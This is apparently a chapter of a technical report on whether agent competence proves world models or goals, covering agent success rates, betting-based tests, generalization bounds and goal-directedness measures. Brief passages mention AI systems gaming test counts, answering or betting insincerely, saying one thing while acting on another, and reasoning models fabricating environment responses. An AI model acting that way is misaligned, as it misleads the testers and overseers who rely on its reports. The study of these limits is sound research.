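### Do errors compound at a constant rate?

If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) assert, without measuring it, that a language model's chance of staying on a valid line of reasoning similarly decays as $p^n$ over $n$ tokens, where $p$ is a reliability, not a transition probability.

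We can test the idea on figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so if the slip rate were constant, their success rates would be the squares of those in the first row, or about 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates are much higher. If the shorter tasks typically take a human three hours and the longer ones six, the agents' October failure rate was equivalent to 0.43% per minute of human work on the shorter tasks but only 0.29% on the longer ones.

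The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. When agents nearly always succeed at some kinds of task and nearly always fail at others, average success falls slowly with task length. People may also be selective about which long tasks they give to an agent. In either case, the earlier formula for compounding slips, which assumes a single reliability $r$ per sub-goal, would underestimate average success on long tasks and greatly overestimate success on the worst ones, on which the premise of Theorem 1 depends.

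If we ignored all this and treated human time as depth, how informative the theorem was would depend on how much time we counted as one sub-goal. Suppose that one sub-goal takes a person a minute and that a deterministic agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a 40-hour week. Then $n$ is 2,400 and $\delta$ is 0.5, and for $p=0.5$ the error is at most 0.02. If a sub-goal takes an hour instead, the bound is 0.16. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. At a minute per sub-goal, 80% success on 16-minute tasks gives a bound of 0.20.

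If frontier agents were as good at diagnostic goals as they are at METR's software tasks, the theorem might be quite informative about them. We can't tell from the published data whether they are. Each transition requires 51 diagnostic goals, so a hundred tasks would cover about two transitions, even if every task were a diagnostic goal. The 20-state environment had 2,000 transitions and 102,000 such goals.

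### Small closed environments

Interactive benchmarks come closer to the theorem's setting. Live Science describes ARC-AGI-3's environments as closed and deterministic. They don't change during the test, and an agent can try things and see what happens.

The theorem is much stronger in deterministic environments, because the bound in Theorem 1 is zero when every transition probability is 0 or 1. A bet on a single attempt is then enough to identify a transition, since only one side can win and any agent with a failure rate below 1 has to choose it. A puzzle with 20 states and five actions would need 2,000 goals instead of 102,000.

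But ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently an agent completes each level and doesn't set goals of this kind. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The human baseline is therefore well short of the best possible policy, so even here the published scores don't determine $\delta$.

The puzzles are also unfamiliar by design. An agent that hasn't yet tried the buttons can only guess, like the agents at the fork in the corridor experiment, so it can't meet the premise at the start. A tester could let it explore first, save the transcript, and then give each diagnostic goal to a separate copy that continues from the transcript. The premise might well hold then, but the transcript would contain much of the recovered world model.

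Good results in one closed environment don't guarantee them in another. Alaswad and colleagues built a small game called FLUX, with rules written entirely in ordinary English. They converted the rules into a simulator and trained reinforcement-learning agents in it, which won about 79% of their games. Frontier language models playing from the text alone won about 11%, and their mistakes included invalid moves and losing track of the state. If both groups faced equally strong opposition, the best policy wins at least 79% of the time, so the language models' win rate was at least 86% lower than the best policy's. A reference agent like this puts a lower limit on $\delta$, whereas a success rate alone gives only an upper limit. The study dates from May 2026, and models released since then may do better. Winning a game is a single objective, so even an optimal player would reveal little about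 the transition probabilities.

### A claims office with 50 states

The premises could perhaps all hold for a simulated business process, such as an insurer's claims office. A claim can be at any of ten stages and its file in any of five conditions, such as "complete" or "disputed", which makes 50 states. In each state the agent has four actions: approve, ask for documents, pass to a manager, or wait. Each action leads to one of at most five states, with fixed probabilities. When a claim closes, a new one opens at the first stage, and the builder makes sure every state can eventually lead to every other. The simulator prints the whole state after each action and keeps its own records where the agent can't reach them.

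With 50 attempts per bet, the number of diagnostic goals is:

| What the tester wants to recover | Transitions | All 51 bets for each | By halving the range each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | 10,000 | 510,000 | 60,000 |
| Only the possible ones, if the builder lists them | 1,000 | 51,000 | 6,000 |
| Only those from one state | 20 | 1,020 | 120 |

A test set the size of METR's would therefore cover about one state out of 50, and only with the shortest method, halving the range. That method is reliable only if the agent is competent on the bets the search reaches, because a single careless first move can send the search to the wrong end of the range.

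If the agent has a failure rate of 0.2, the bound is 0.063 for an outcome with probability 0.2 and 0.034 for one with probability 0.05, both better than guessing zero. For a 1% chance that a claim goes missing, the bound is 0.016, which is worse than guessing zero. The tester would need at least 124 attempts per bet to beat that guess.

Playing out the bets would be expensive. If it takes ten actions to get back to the right state after each attempt, one bet takes 500 actions, and playing 51,000 bets eight times each takes about 200 million. But after the opening, the agent only has to keep trying, so a simple script could do the rest. In fact nobody needs to play the bets at all, because the tester knows the simulator's probabilities and can calculate each side's chance of winning. If the chosen side would win 45% of the time and the other 55%, the agent falls short by 18%. The tester can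 check the premise on every goal this way, with one answer from the model for each. (How to certify it from a sample of goals is a separate statistical problem.)

The agent also has to learn the probabilities from data. Suppose it has records of 100 past attempts at each action in each state. Even if it analyzes them carefully, it could easily estimate a probability of 0.3 as 0.346, which is one standard error too high. It would then bet on more than 16 successes in 50, although the chance of that is only 32%. The best policy uses the true probability and makes the opposite bet, so the agent would fall short of it by 54%. A low failure rate therefore requires plenty of data as well as good reasoning. Richens and colleagues similarly say that an agent can meet their premise only where it is feasible to learn how the environment works.

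Each test question now amounts to whether more than $k$ successes in 50 attempts are more likely than not, and the tester could learn nearly as much by asking the model for the probability directly. The script carries out the long sequence of actions that made the goals deep. To keep that sequence in the test, the tester would have to let the model play out the bets itself. The model's failure rate would then include slips, refusals and attempts to game the count, and the tester would again have to measure it separately for each goal.

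## What the search for nonvacuous generalization bounds teaches

A tester who can try only some of the diagnostic goals must draw a conclusion about the rest. Learning theorists have a similar problem with neural networks, because they want to guarantee a network's performance on new examples but can measure only its performance on the training examples. Until 2017, their guarantees were vacuous for networks with more parameters than training examples. The methods that changed this partly carry over to tests of an agent's world model.

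### Why classical bounds exceeded 100%

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new examples, calculated from its error on the training examples. It holds with a stated confidence, because the training examples might be unrepresentative.

If someone chooses a model first and then collects $N$ independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the model's true error rate is at most $\sqrt{\log 20/(2N)}$ above the observed one, where log is the natural logarithm. With 55,000 examples, that margin is about half a percentage point.

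Training instead chooses the model after seeing the examples, so the model may fit them partly by luck. The classical solution, uniform convergence, is a limit that holds for every model that training could have chosen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, derives the simplest version by combining Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their chances. With $M$ possible models, the margin grows to $\sqrt{\log(20M)/(2N)}$.

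For neural networks, $M$ is enormous. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) includes a network with 471,000 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there are about $2^{15{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks, and the margin is 9.7. The upper bound on the share of new images the network gets wrong is then 970%, while the actual share was 1.8%.

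Measuring the size of the set more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network of this kind on random labels. It got 0.7% of the training images wrong and 51% of the new ones, about what guessing would give. A limit that covers every network of this design must also cover that one, so it must allow a gap of about 50 points between the error on training images and the error on new ones.

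### A bound from compressed size

One way out is to measure something about the trained network that distinguishes it from the bad networks in the set. For example, one can measure how far it compresses. Suppose we fix a code in advance that writes any network as a string of bits. Few networks have short strings, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the data by luck. If the trained network takes $C$ bits, then with 95% confidence

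$$\text{error on new examples}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log 20}{2N}}.$$

A hypothetical case from Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, shows how this works. ImageNet has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Suppose a network gets 10% of its training images and 30% of new images wrong, and compresses to 30 KiB, which is 245,760 bits. The square root is then

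$$\sqrt{\frac{170{,}348+25+3}{2{,}400{,}000}}\approx0.27,$$

so the bound is 37%, fairly close to the true 30%.

The smallest effective size they achieved was 350 KiB, with a training error of 35%. For those values, the formula gives a bound of 126%. With a tighter inequality, they proved that the error was below 96.5%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so this bound isn't vacuous, but the pruned network was wrong on only about 40% of validation images.

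The year before, Dziugaite and Roy had instead measured how much they could disturb a network's weights without spoiling its predictions. Their method, PAC-Bayes, replaces the trained network with a random one that draws its weights from a distribution around the trained values. The penalty in the bound depends on how far that distribution is from one fixed before training. The networks were trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, where guessing is wrong half the time. The bounds on error were between 16% and 22%, and the randomised networks' measured error was 3–4%. For the network trained on random labels, the same calculation gave a bound of 135%, so the method didn't certify a network that had only memorised.

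Both results cover an altered network, and a guarantee for that network doesn't automatically hold for the original. Dziugaite and Roy bounded the randomised network, and Zhou and colleagues bounded a compressed one with noise added to its weights, as both groups made clear. Better compression later lowered the error bound for handwritten digits from 46% to 11.55%, according to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), but the bound for ImageNet fell only to 94.1%.

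### Bounds for language models

Language models were harder to bound. The usual measure of their error is bits of surprise per token, which has no maximum because a model can give the token that comes next a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The tokens in a document also depend on each other, so they aren't independent examples.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first problem by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the surprise. They dealt with the second by counting each document as one example, which left far fewer examples and forced them to compress the model severely. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, they obtained a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The ordinary model scored 4.35 bits on validation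 text, but its bound was 70.76, much worse than random guessing. The compressed model scored 10.53 and often wrote ungrammatical text.

Random guessing is also a very weak standard for a language model. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) calculated bounds for much simpler predictors on the same collection of text. A predictor based only on token frequencies had a bound of 11.3 bits, and one that also used the previous token had a bound of 10.5. The two papers average over text slightly differently, but the bound of 12.12 doesn't seem to rule out a model that predicts worse than a table of token frequencies.

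The 2024 paper got much better bounds by treating each token as a data point. Its bound for GPT-2 Small was 7.6 bits, which beats both simple predictors. For Meta's LLaMA2-70B, with weights rounded to two bits each, the bound was 6.39 bits, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. But the paper also bounded a different quantity. Its guarantee covers new continuations of passages already in the data, not new passages.

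The bounds also rank the models badly. LLaMA2-7B has a tighter bound (4.28 bits) than the 70B model, although the larger model fits the text better. The formula's penalty for the larger model's size outweighs the gain from its better predictions, so a looser bound is not evidence of a worse model.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computing. For a typical model rounded to three bits per parameter, they calculated that the gap between training loss and loss on new text is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Adding the training loss of about 2 nats gives an upper bound of 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. They also argue that the gap shrinks as models grow, partly because rounding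 damages larger models less. They acknowledge that their argument shows that a model contains little information for its size but doesn't explain why.

Other papers base their bounds on different properties or study different kinds of training. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses sparse features extracted from a model's internal activity. Its bounds for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B are nonvacuous, but they loosen when fewer examples are available to calibrate the features. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) obtains nonvacuous bounds for standard networks trained on handwritten digits with a method that limits the influence of any single example. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the search to models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

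### When a valid bound explains little

Learning theorists wanted small bounds, but they also wanted to explain why networks generalise, which a valid bound can fail to do. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proposed that as the training set size $N$ grows, a bound should at least fall at the same rate as the error. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits and found that the error fell roughly as $N^{-0.43}$, while several well-known bounds grew at least as fast as $N^{0.68}$. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by almost two thirds and make the bounds at least 4.8 times as large.

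They then proved that uniform convergence can fail completely, even when it covers only networks that training would produce and that have a true error below some small $\epsilon$. Uniform convergence requires a single limit on the gap for all of these networks on the same dataset. In their examples, for almost any dataset, training on some other dataset would produce a network that has a true error below $\epsilon$ but is wrong on every example in the first dataset. That network's gap is at least $1-\epsilon$, so the limit must be at least that large, and the bound is almost vacuous.

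Several replies keep uniform convergence but change what it is applied to. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply it to a surrogate, a related predictor whose generalization gap is easier to control, and then bound the trained predictor's error in terms of the surrogate's. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) restricts the set to predictors with zero training error, which excludes the troublesome cases. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) uses this idea to explain why some linear models predict well despite fitting the noise in their data. These replies show that uniform convergence is still useful in some settings, but none gives a tight bound for a modern network on real data. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) makes a similar point about replies that need a surrogate or a restricted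 setting.

Probably no generalization bound is tight in every case. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for networks with many more parameters than training examples, no bound calculated from the training data and the trained network can be close to the true error for all training algorithms and all sources of data.

Nagarajan and Kolter's criterion is also a useful test for necessity theorems. A bound on an agent's world model should tighten as the agent improves. Theorem 1 failed this test in Richens and colleagues' experiment, where the recovered models became more accurate with training but the failure rate stayed at 1. Average regret falls as an agent improves, so it is a better quantity to certify.

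### A certificate from 10,000 bets

One can estimate average regret from a random sample of bets and use the estimate in Nayebi's theorem. The simulated claims office, with exactly five possible outcomes for each action, has 1,000 possible transitions. If each bet concerns 1,000 attempts, each transition has 1,001 values of $k$, which makes about a million bets in total.

The tester first fixes the model and its harness, then draws 10,000 bets independently, with every transition and every value of $k$ equally likely. The tester gives each bet to a fresh copy of the agent and, as before, calculates the regret of each choice from the simulator's probabilities.

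Suppose the average regret in the sample is 2%. This is realistic. If an action's five outcomes have probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, an agent that estimates each one from 100 past attempts, and bets accordingly, has an average regret of about 2%. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 95% confident that the average over all million bets is at most

$$0.02+\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2\times10{,}000}}\approx0.02+0.012=0.032.$$

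Nayebi's bound has two main terms. With five outcomes per action, the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is at most 0.4, whatever the probabilities are. At the middling setting used earlier ($t\approx1.73$ and $c\approx0.67$), the average error is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\times1.73\times0.4}{\sqrt{1000}}+\frac{0.032}{0.67}\ \approx\ 0.044+0.048\ =\ 0.092,$$

plus a remainder of order 1/1000. Guessing zero would give an average error of 0.2, and guessing that all five outcomes are equally likely would give 0.16. The certificate beats both. The agent's actual average error is about 0.026, so the bound is 3.5 times too large, which is respectable compared with the bounds for image classifiers.

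An agent with a trillion parameters needs no more bets than one with a thousand, because nobody used these bets to train it. The tester needs the union bound if they try many versions of the agent on the same bets and report the best. Trying 1,000 different prompts, for example, raises the margin from 0.012 to 0.022.

The choice of distribution matters more. If the tester sampled from all 10,000 transitions, including the impossible ones, always guessing zero would give an average error of only 0.02. The bound would be about 0.021 even if the agent made no mistakes in the sample and the tester chose the best values of $t$ and $c$. A certificate should therefore include the distribution of bets and the best trivial guess for that distribution.

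A sample of this size can't certify the premise of Theorem 1. If the agent gets none of the 10,000 bets badly wrong, we can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than 0.03% of all the bets badly wrong. That still allows about 300 bad mistakes among the million, and even one may violate that premise. Similarly, the certificate for average regret limits the average error over 1,000 transitions but guarantees almost nothing about any particular one, such as the chance that a claim goes missing.

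### Measuring regret without knowing the best choice

The main obstacle is that regret compares the agent's choice with the best possible choice, so the tester must know which side of a bet is better and by how much. That requires the transition probability that the certificate is about. The builder of a simulator knows this probability, so the method works in a simulator, but only as an audit, like Lu and colleagues' test for single transitions.

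On real events, the tester can see only whether the agent wins. As with ordinary success rates, this still bounds average regret, which can't exceed the rate at which the agent loses.

This limit works well for long bets because when a bet covers 1,000 attempts, most values of $k$ are far from the expected number of successes, and one side is almost certain to win. With the probabilities above, a perfect agent would lose about 0.8% of the bets, and the agent that learned from 100 attempts would lose about 2.7%. Adding the margin of 1.2% gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the second agent's average regret, and Nayebi's theorem then bounds the average error at 0.10 instead of 0.09. The tester would not need to know any of the probabilities in advance.

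But playing out ten thousand bets of 1,000 attempts each takes 10 million attempts, or about 10,000 for each transition. A tester who counted the successes in that many attempts would know each probability to within about 0.01. So the data needed to prove that the agent has a rough model would be enough to build a much more accurate one.

Shorter bets take less testing, but losing one is weak evidence of regret. If a bet covers one attempt, and the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect agent loses a quarter of the time. The tester can't tell how many of an agent's losses are bad luck. Many real events, such as a particular court case, happen only once, so bets on them can't cover more than one attempt.

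### Asking for predictions instead

A tester could skip the bets, ask the model for each probability and score the answers. In a simulator, this takes one question per transition, and the tester can subtract each answer from the true value. For the claims office, the tester would need 1,000 questions to compute the average error of 0.026 exactly, without sampling or a theorem.

When the tester doesn't know the probabilities, the usual method is the Brier score. If the model predicts $r$ for an event, the score is $(r-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is $p$, the average score is

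$$(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second part is unavoidable chance, and the tester doesn't know how large it is. This is the same obstacle as before, but it is easier to get around.

If the event can be repeated, two independent attempts, with results $y_1$ and $y_2$, are enough. The product $(r-y_1)(r-y_2)$ has an average of exactly $(r-p)^2$, so the unavoidable part disappears. The product lies between $-1/4$ and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with a margin 1.25 times as large as for regret. For the same agent, 10,000 predictions would give an upper limit of about 0.0165 on the mean squared error. The average error can't exceed the square root of that limit, about 0.13.

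| What the tester has | Method | Attempts needed | Average error of at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 10,000 bets and Nayebi's theorem | None | 0.09 |
| The true probabilities | 1,000 predictions, checked directly | None | 0.026 |
| Only the results of attempts | 10,000 bets and Nayebi's theorem | 10 million | 0.10 |
| Only the results of attempts | 10,000 predictions, two attempts each | 20,000 | 0.13 |
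| Only the results of attempts | 40,000 predictions, two attempts each | 80,000 | 0.09 |

If an event happens only once, the tester can still compare the model with a trivial predictor on the same events. The unavoidable part of the score is the same for both, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. Suppose that over 10,000 independent events the model's average score is 0.15 and the trivial predictor's is 0.20. The difference is 0.05, with a margin of about 0.024. We can be 95% confident that the model's mean squared error is at least 0.025 lower than the trivial predictor's, although we still don't know how large the model's error is.

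Nayebi's theorem about bets against lotteries is closely related to this kind of scoring, because the bets are a way to obtain a Brier score from an agent that only makes choices. Suppose an agent believes an event has probability $r$ when its true probability is $p$, and chooses the event over any lottery whose chance of winning is below $r$. If the lotteries' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent wins with probability $rp+(1-r^2)/2$. This is highest when $r=p$, and any other $r$ falls short of that maximum by $(r-p)^2/2$. The mean squared error is therefore twice the average shortfall, which explains the term $2\bar\delta$ in the theorem.

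That seems to be the theorems' main practical advantage. They apply to agents that can't state a probability, such as a robot or a program that plays a game. They might also help with a language model that says one thing and acts on another. For example, a model might say that 1% of claims go missing but never take the precautions this would justify. But a bet in a prompt is also a question, so a model that answers questions insincerely could bet insincerely too. The tester would learn more from choices the agent makes in its ordinary work, but that work rarely includes the right bets.

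Generalization bounds are also poor measures of error. Dziugaite and Roy proved bounds of 16–22% for their randomised networks, but simply testing the original networks on 10,000 held-out images showed that their error was about 2% or less. Zhou and colleagues say that such bounds are meant to give evidence that some property, such as compressibility, helps to explain why networks generalise. A necessity theorem could be valuable in the same way if it explained why agents that are good at ordinary tasks have world models. Its premise would then have to describe competence at those tasks, and competence at betting on the number of successes is a poor substitute.

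## Whether competence could prove goal-directed structure

An agent could know exactly how often each button works without wanting the lamp to be any particular colour. A world model is therefore not enough to make a system goal-directed. In the sense used here, a goal-directed system has three parts:

- a representation of the outcomes that could happen;
- a ranking of those outcomes;
- a process that predicts what each action would lead to and picks one whose outcome ranks highly.

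On the original machine, button A turns the lamp green 70% of the time and button B 40%. A program could have all three parts by storing both numbers, ranking green above red and pressing the button more likely to give green. Another program could consist of the single instruction "press A". It would make the same choices, but it would contain no ranking that someone could reverse.

### Given goals and goals of its own

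A language model told to turn the lamp green may have all three parts while it works, but its ranking comes from the prompt. If told to turn the lamp red, it would pursue red. A system has a goal of its own if it keeps the same ranking from one prompt to the next and that ranking affects its actions whatever the prompt.

The world-model theorems can't prove that a competent agent has goal-directed structure, because they take the goal as an input. Suppose two agents respond identically to every stated goal, but when no goal is stated, one does nothing and the other keeps the lamp green. Theorem 1 has the same consequences for both.

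The premise of Theorem 1 leaves the agent little room to pursue its own goals in its opening choices. In the case with $p=0.3$, 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the agent had a free choice on only one of the 51 bets. If it used that choice to press button A because it liked A, the outsider would estimate $p$ as 0.28 instead of 0.30 and notice nothing odd. But the given goals have no deadline, so the agent could also press B a thousand times between attempts for its own purposes, and its failure rate would still be zero. Perfect competence at the given goals therefore doesn't show whether the agent has a goal of its own.

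Tests of language models have the same limitation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, say that they assess only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and the model could be pursuing those aims at the expense of the stated one.

### The agent-like structure problem

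To prove that a system has a goal of its own, a theorem would need a premise that doesn't mention instructions. Thomas Kwa proposed one and offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) explains what would count as a solution. The premise is that a system steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. The hope is to prove that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or more powerful. Wentworth later added that the steering must be robust.

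Wentworth uses "search" to mean a process that accepts problems from a broad range and returns plans that solve them, and that exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. It doesn't have to try every possible action. The world model, also a separate part, takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. The conclusion is a claim about structure because it requires these parts to be separate.

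Wentworth gives no credit to theorems that prove only behavioural equivalence, such as the good regulator theorem. He also rules out solutions that assume an environment without hidden states. Richens and colleagues' theorem would fail to meet both requirements.

Kwa's conclusion does not mention a ranking but seems to imply one. If the search process can work on many problems but the system keeps steering towards the same few states, something must keep giving the search the same goal. That could be a standing instruction in the prompt, so if "the system" includes the prompt, even this theorem would not show that the model has a goal of its own.

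### Steering without planning

Commenters on Wentworth's post suggested several systems that steer the world without planning. A black hole draws in distant matter, and a nuclear bomb reliably destroys whatever is nearby. One commenter proposed excluding bombs by requiring the system's actions to depend on the situation. A virus can make a whole population cough, and a script that exploits an unknown software flaw can take over many computers. Neither is robust, because people develop immunity and patch software.

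A thermostat passes both tests. It responds to the temperature, and it works despite cold nights, open windows and crowds of visitors. To exclude it, the premise would have to include obstacles that a simple feedback rule can't overcome, such as someone disconnecting the heater.

Natural selection is a harder case. It spreads species across the world and adapts them to new obstacles, but it's unclear where its world model or search process would be. A commenter compared it to a computer that sends out robots each day and copies the most productive ones the next. The computer could steer towards the same result much faster if it learned to predict how each design would perform and searched for the best one. It would then have an obvious world model and search process.

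A system can also use the results of a search someone else did earlier. For a 625-square maze like the one in Lu and colleagues' experiment, a table could list the best move for every combination of position and destination. It would have 390,625 two-bit entries and take up about 98 kilobytes. An agent with this table could take the shortest route between any two squares without searching. Learned habits and rules of thumb work similarly, though they usually cover more situations with less storage and make some mistakes.

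Even a system that plans may not have separate parts for beliefs and planning. One commenter described an algorithm that starts with some plan and repeatedly samples a batch of possible world models. The algorithm adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, giving more weight to those that fit the observations better. The commenter argued that it should reach the same plan as a system that settles its beliefs first, even though it never stores those beliefs. The algorithm would generally need more computation, so a theorem might still show that the most efficient systems keep beliefs and planning separate.

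### Why behaviour leaves goals open

Even if a theorem proved that a system had some ranking, we might not be able to tell which one. Every policy maximises some reward, because we can define a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows an agent's whole policy and wants to infer its reward function. The observer also has to infer the agent's planner, which is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For example, an agent that always presses A on the original machine might:

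- want green and choose well;
- want red and choose as badly as possible;
- want to press A and not care about the lamp;
- want nothing and press A regardless.

If we knew an agent was optimal, watching it in enough different environments could reveal its reward function, apart from differences of scale that don't affect choices. More environments may not help if we don't know how rational the agent is, because an agent that wants red and always chooses badly behaves like one that wants green and always chooses well.

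Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Once the policy has been described, a few more instructions are enough to describe an agent that wants nothing and follows that policy. A realistic explanation has to describe the agent's wants and its biases separately, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as short as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann present these claims as semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language.

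If an AI system chose one of the compatible reward functions and maximised it on someone's behalf, that person's loss could be at least half as large as the worst possible, and nothing in their behaviour could rule this out.

Dismissing the idea that the agent wants red and chooses badly, as most people would, requires assuming that it chooses well by its own standards. A theorem that relied on this assumption would already assume part of the goal-directed structure it was meant to prove.

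Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume much more in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their agent has a causal world model, maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. They show that its choices in a new environment may still be unpredictable.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. During training, 40% of patients had a particular level of blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 worked for everyone and treatment 0 for half. The AI now has to treat patients who all take a second drug that brings them to this level. Treatment 1's better results in training don't guarantee that the AI will choose it, because patients who reach this level naturally may differ from the rest. Two world models fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions for the new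 patients. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

The bounds concern the preference gap, which is how much better one treatment is than the other according to the AI's own model. An observer can predict that the AI will reject treatment 0 only if the gap in favour of treatment 1 must be above zero. In this example, the smallest possible gap is

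$$q(1+g)-1,$$

where $q$ is the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure and $g$ is treatment 1's advantage among them. With $q=0.4$ and $g=0.5$, this is $-0.4$, so the AI might prefer either treatment. The observer could predict its choice only if more than two thirds of the training patients had been at the new level. If the AI ignored differences smaller than 0.1, that share would rise to 73%.

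Bellot and colleagues also calculate the bounds under weaker assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact predictions in training and a known goal | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Predictions within a total variation distance of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI counts at least 90% of apparently healthy outcomes as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
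| An unspecified change in the new environment | −1 | −1 |

The last row excludes nothing, because the gap can never be below −1. Observing competent behaviour in several environments can tighten the bounds, so Wentworth's later requirement that the steering be robust matters. But tightening them enough may require observing the agent in conditions very similar to the new ones.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

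Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness without proving anything about structure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some utility predicts its behaviour. For a single decision among $m$ actions, they consider policies that choose each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\times\text{expected utility})$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. The score is

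$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb E\left[\log\pi_\beta(\text{action})-\log\frac1m\right],$$

where the average is over the actions the system actually takes. It measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the actions than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.19. If it always does, it gets the maximum score of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

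MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region on a grid of 40 squares from one square to four. The optimal policy's goal-directedness score for that region fell, because many policies can achieve an easy goal, which makes success weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score stayed high when their algorithm could choose the utility function itself, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

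The measure scores a system only on its behaviour, so a planner and a lookup table that make the same choices get the same score. The score also depends on which variables the utility function can include. If it can include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy maximises some reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

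Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and researchers must decide which goal to test. Adding a second mouse that reacts to the first can make the calculation intractable. They conclude that these measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, but a good fit can still be informative. Once someone has chosen the variables, the first mouse's score of 0.19 does not depend on who calculates it.

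Everitt and colleagues measure something else, which is how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

$$\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities}-\text{random performance}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5–10 cm tall, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing it on the steps of the task separately. Suppose two random blocks would give a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 17.4 cm, and it builds one of 16.8 cm. The model has then gained 1.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is $1.8/2.4=0.75$.

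The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses.

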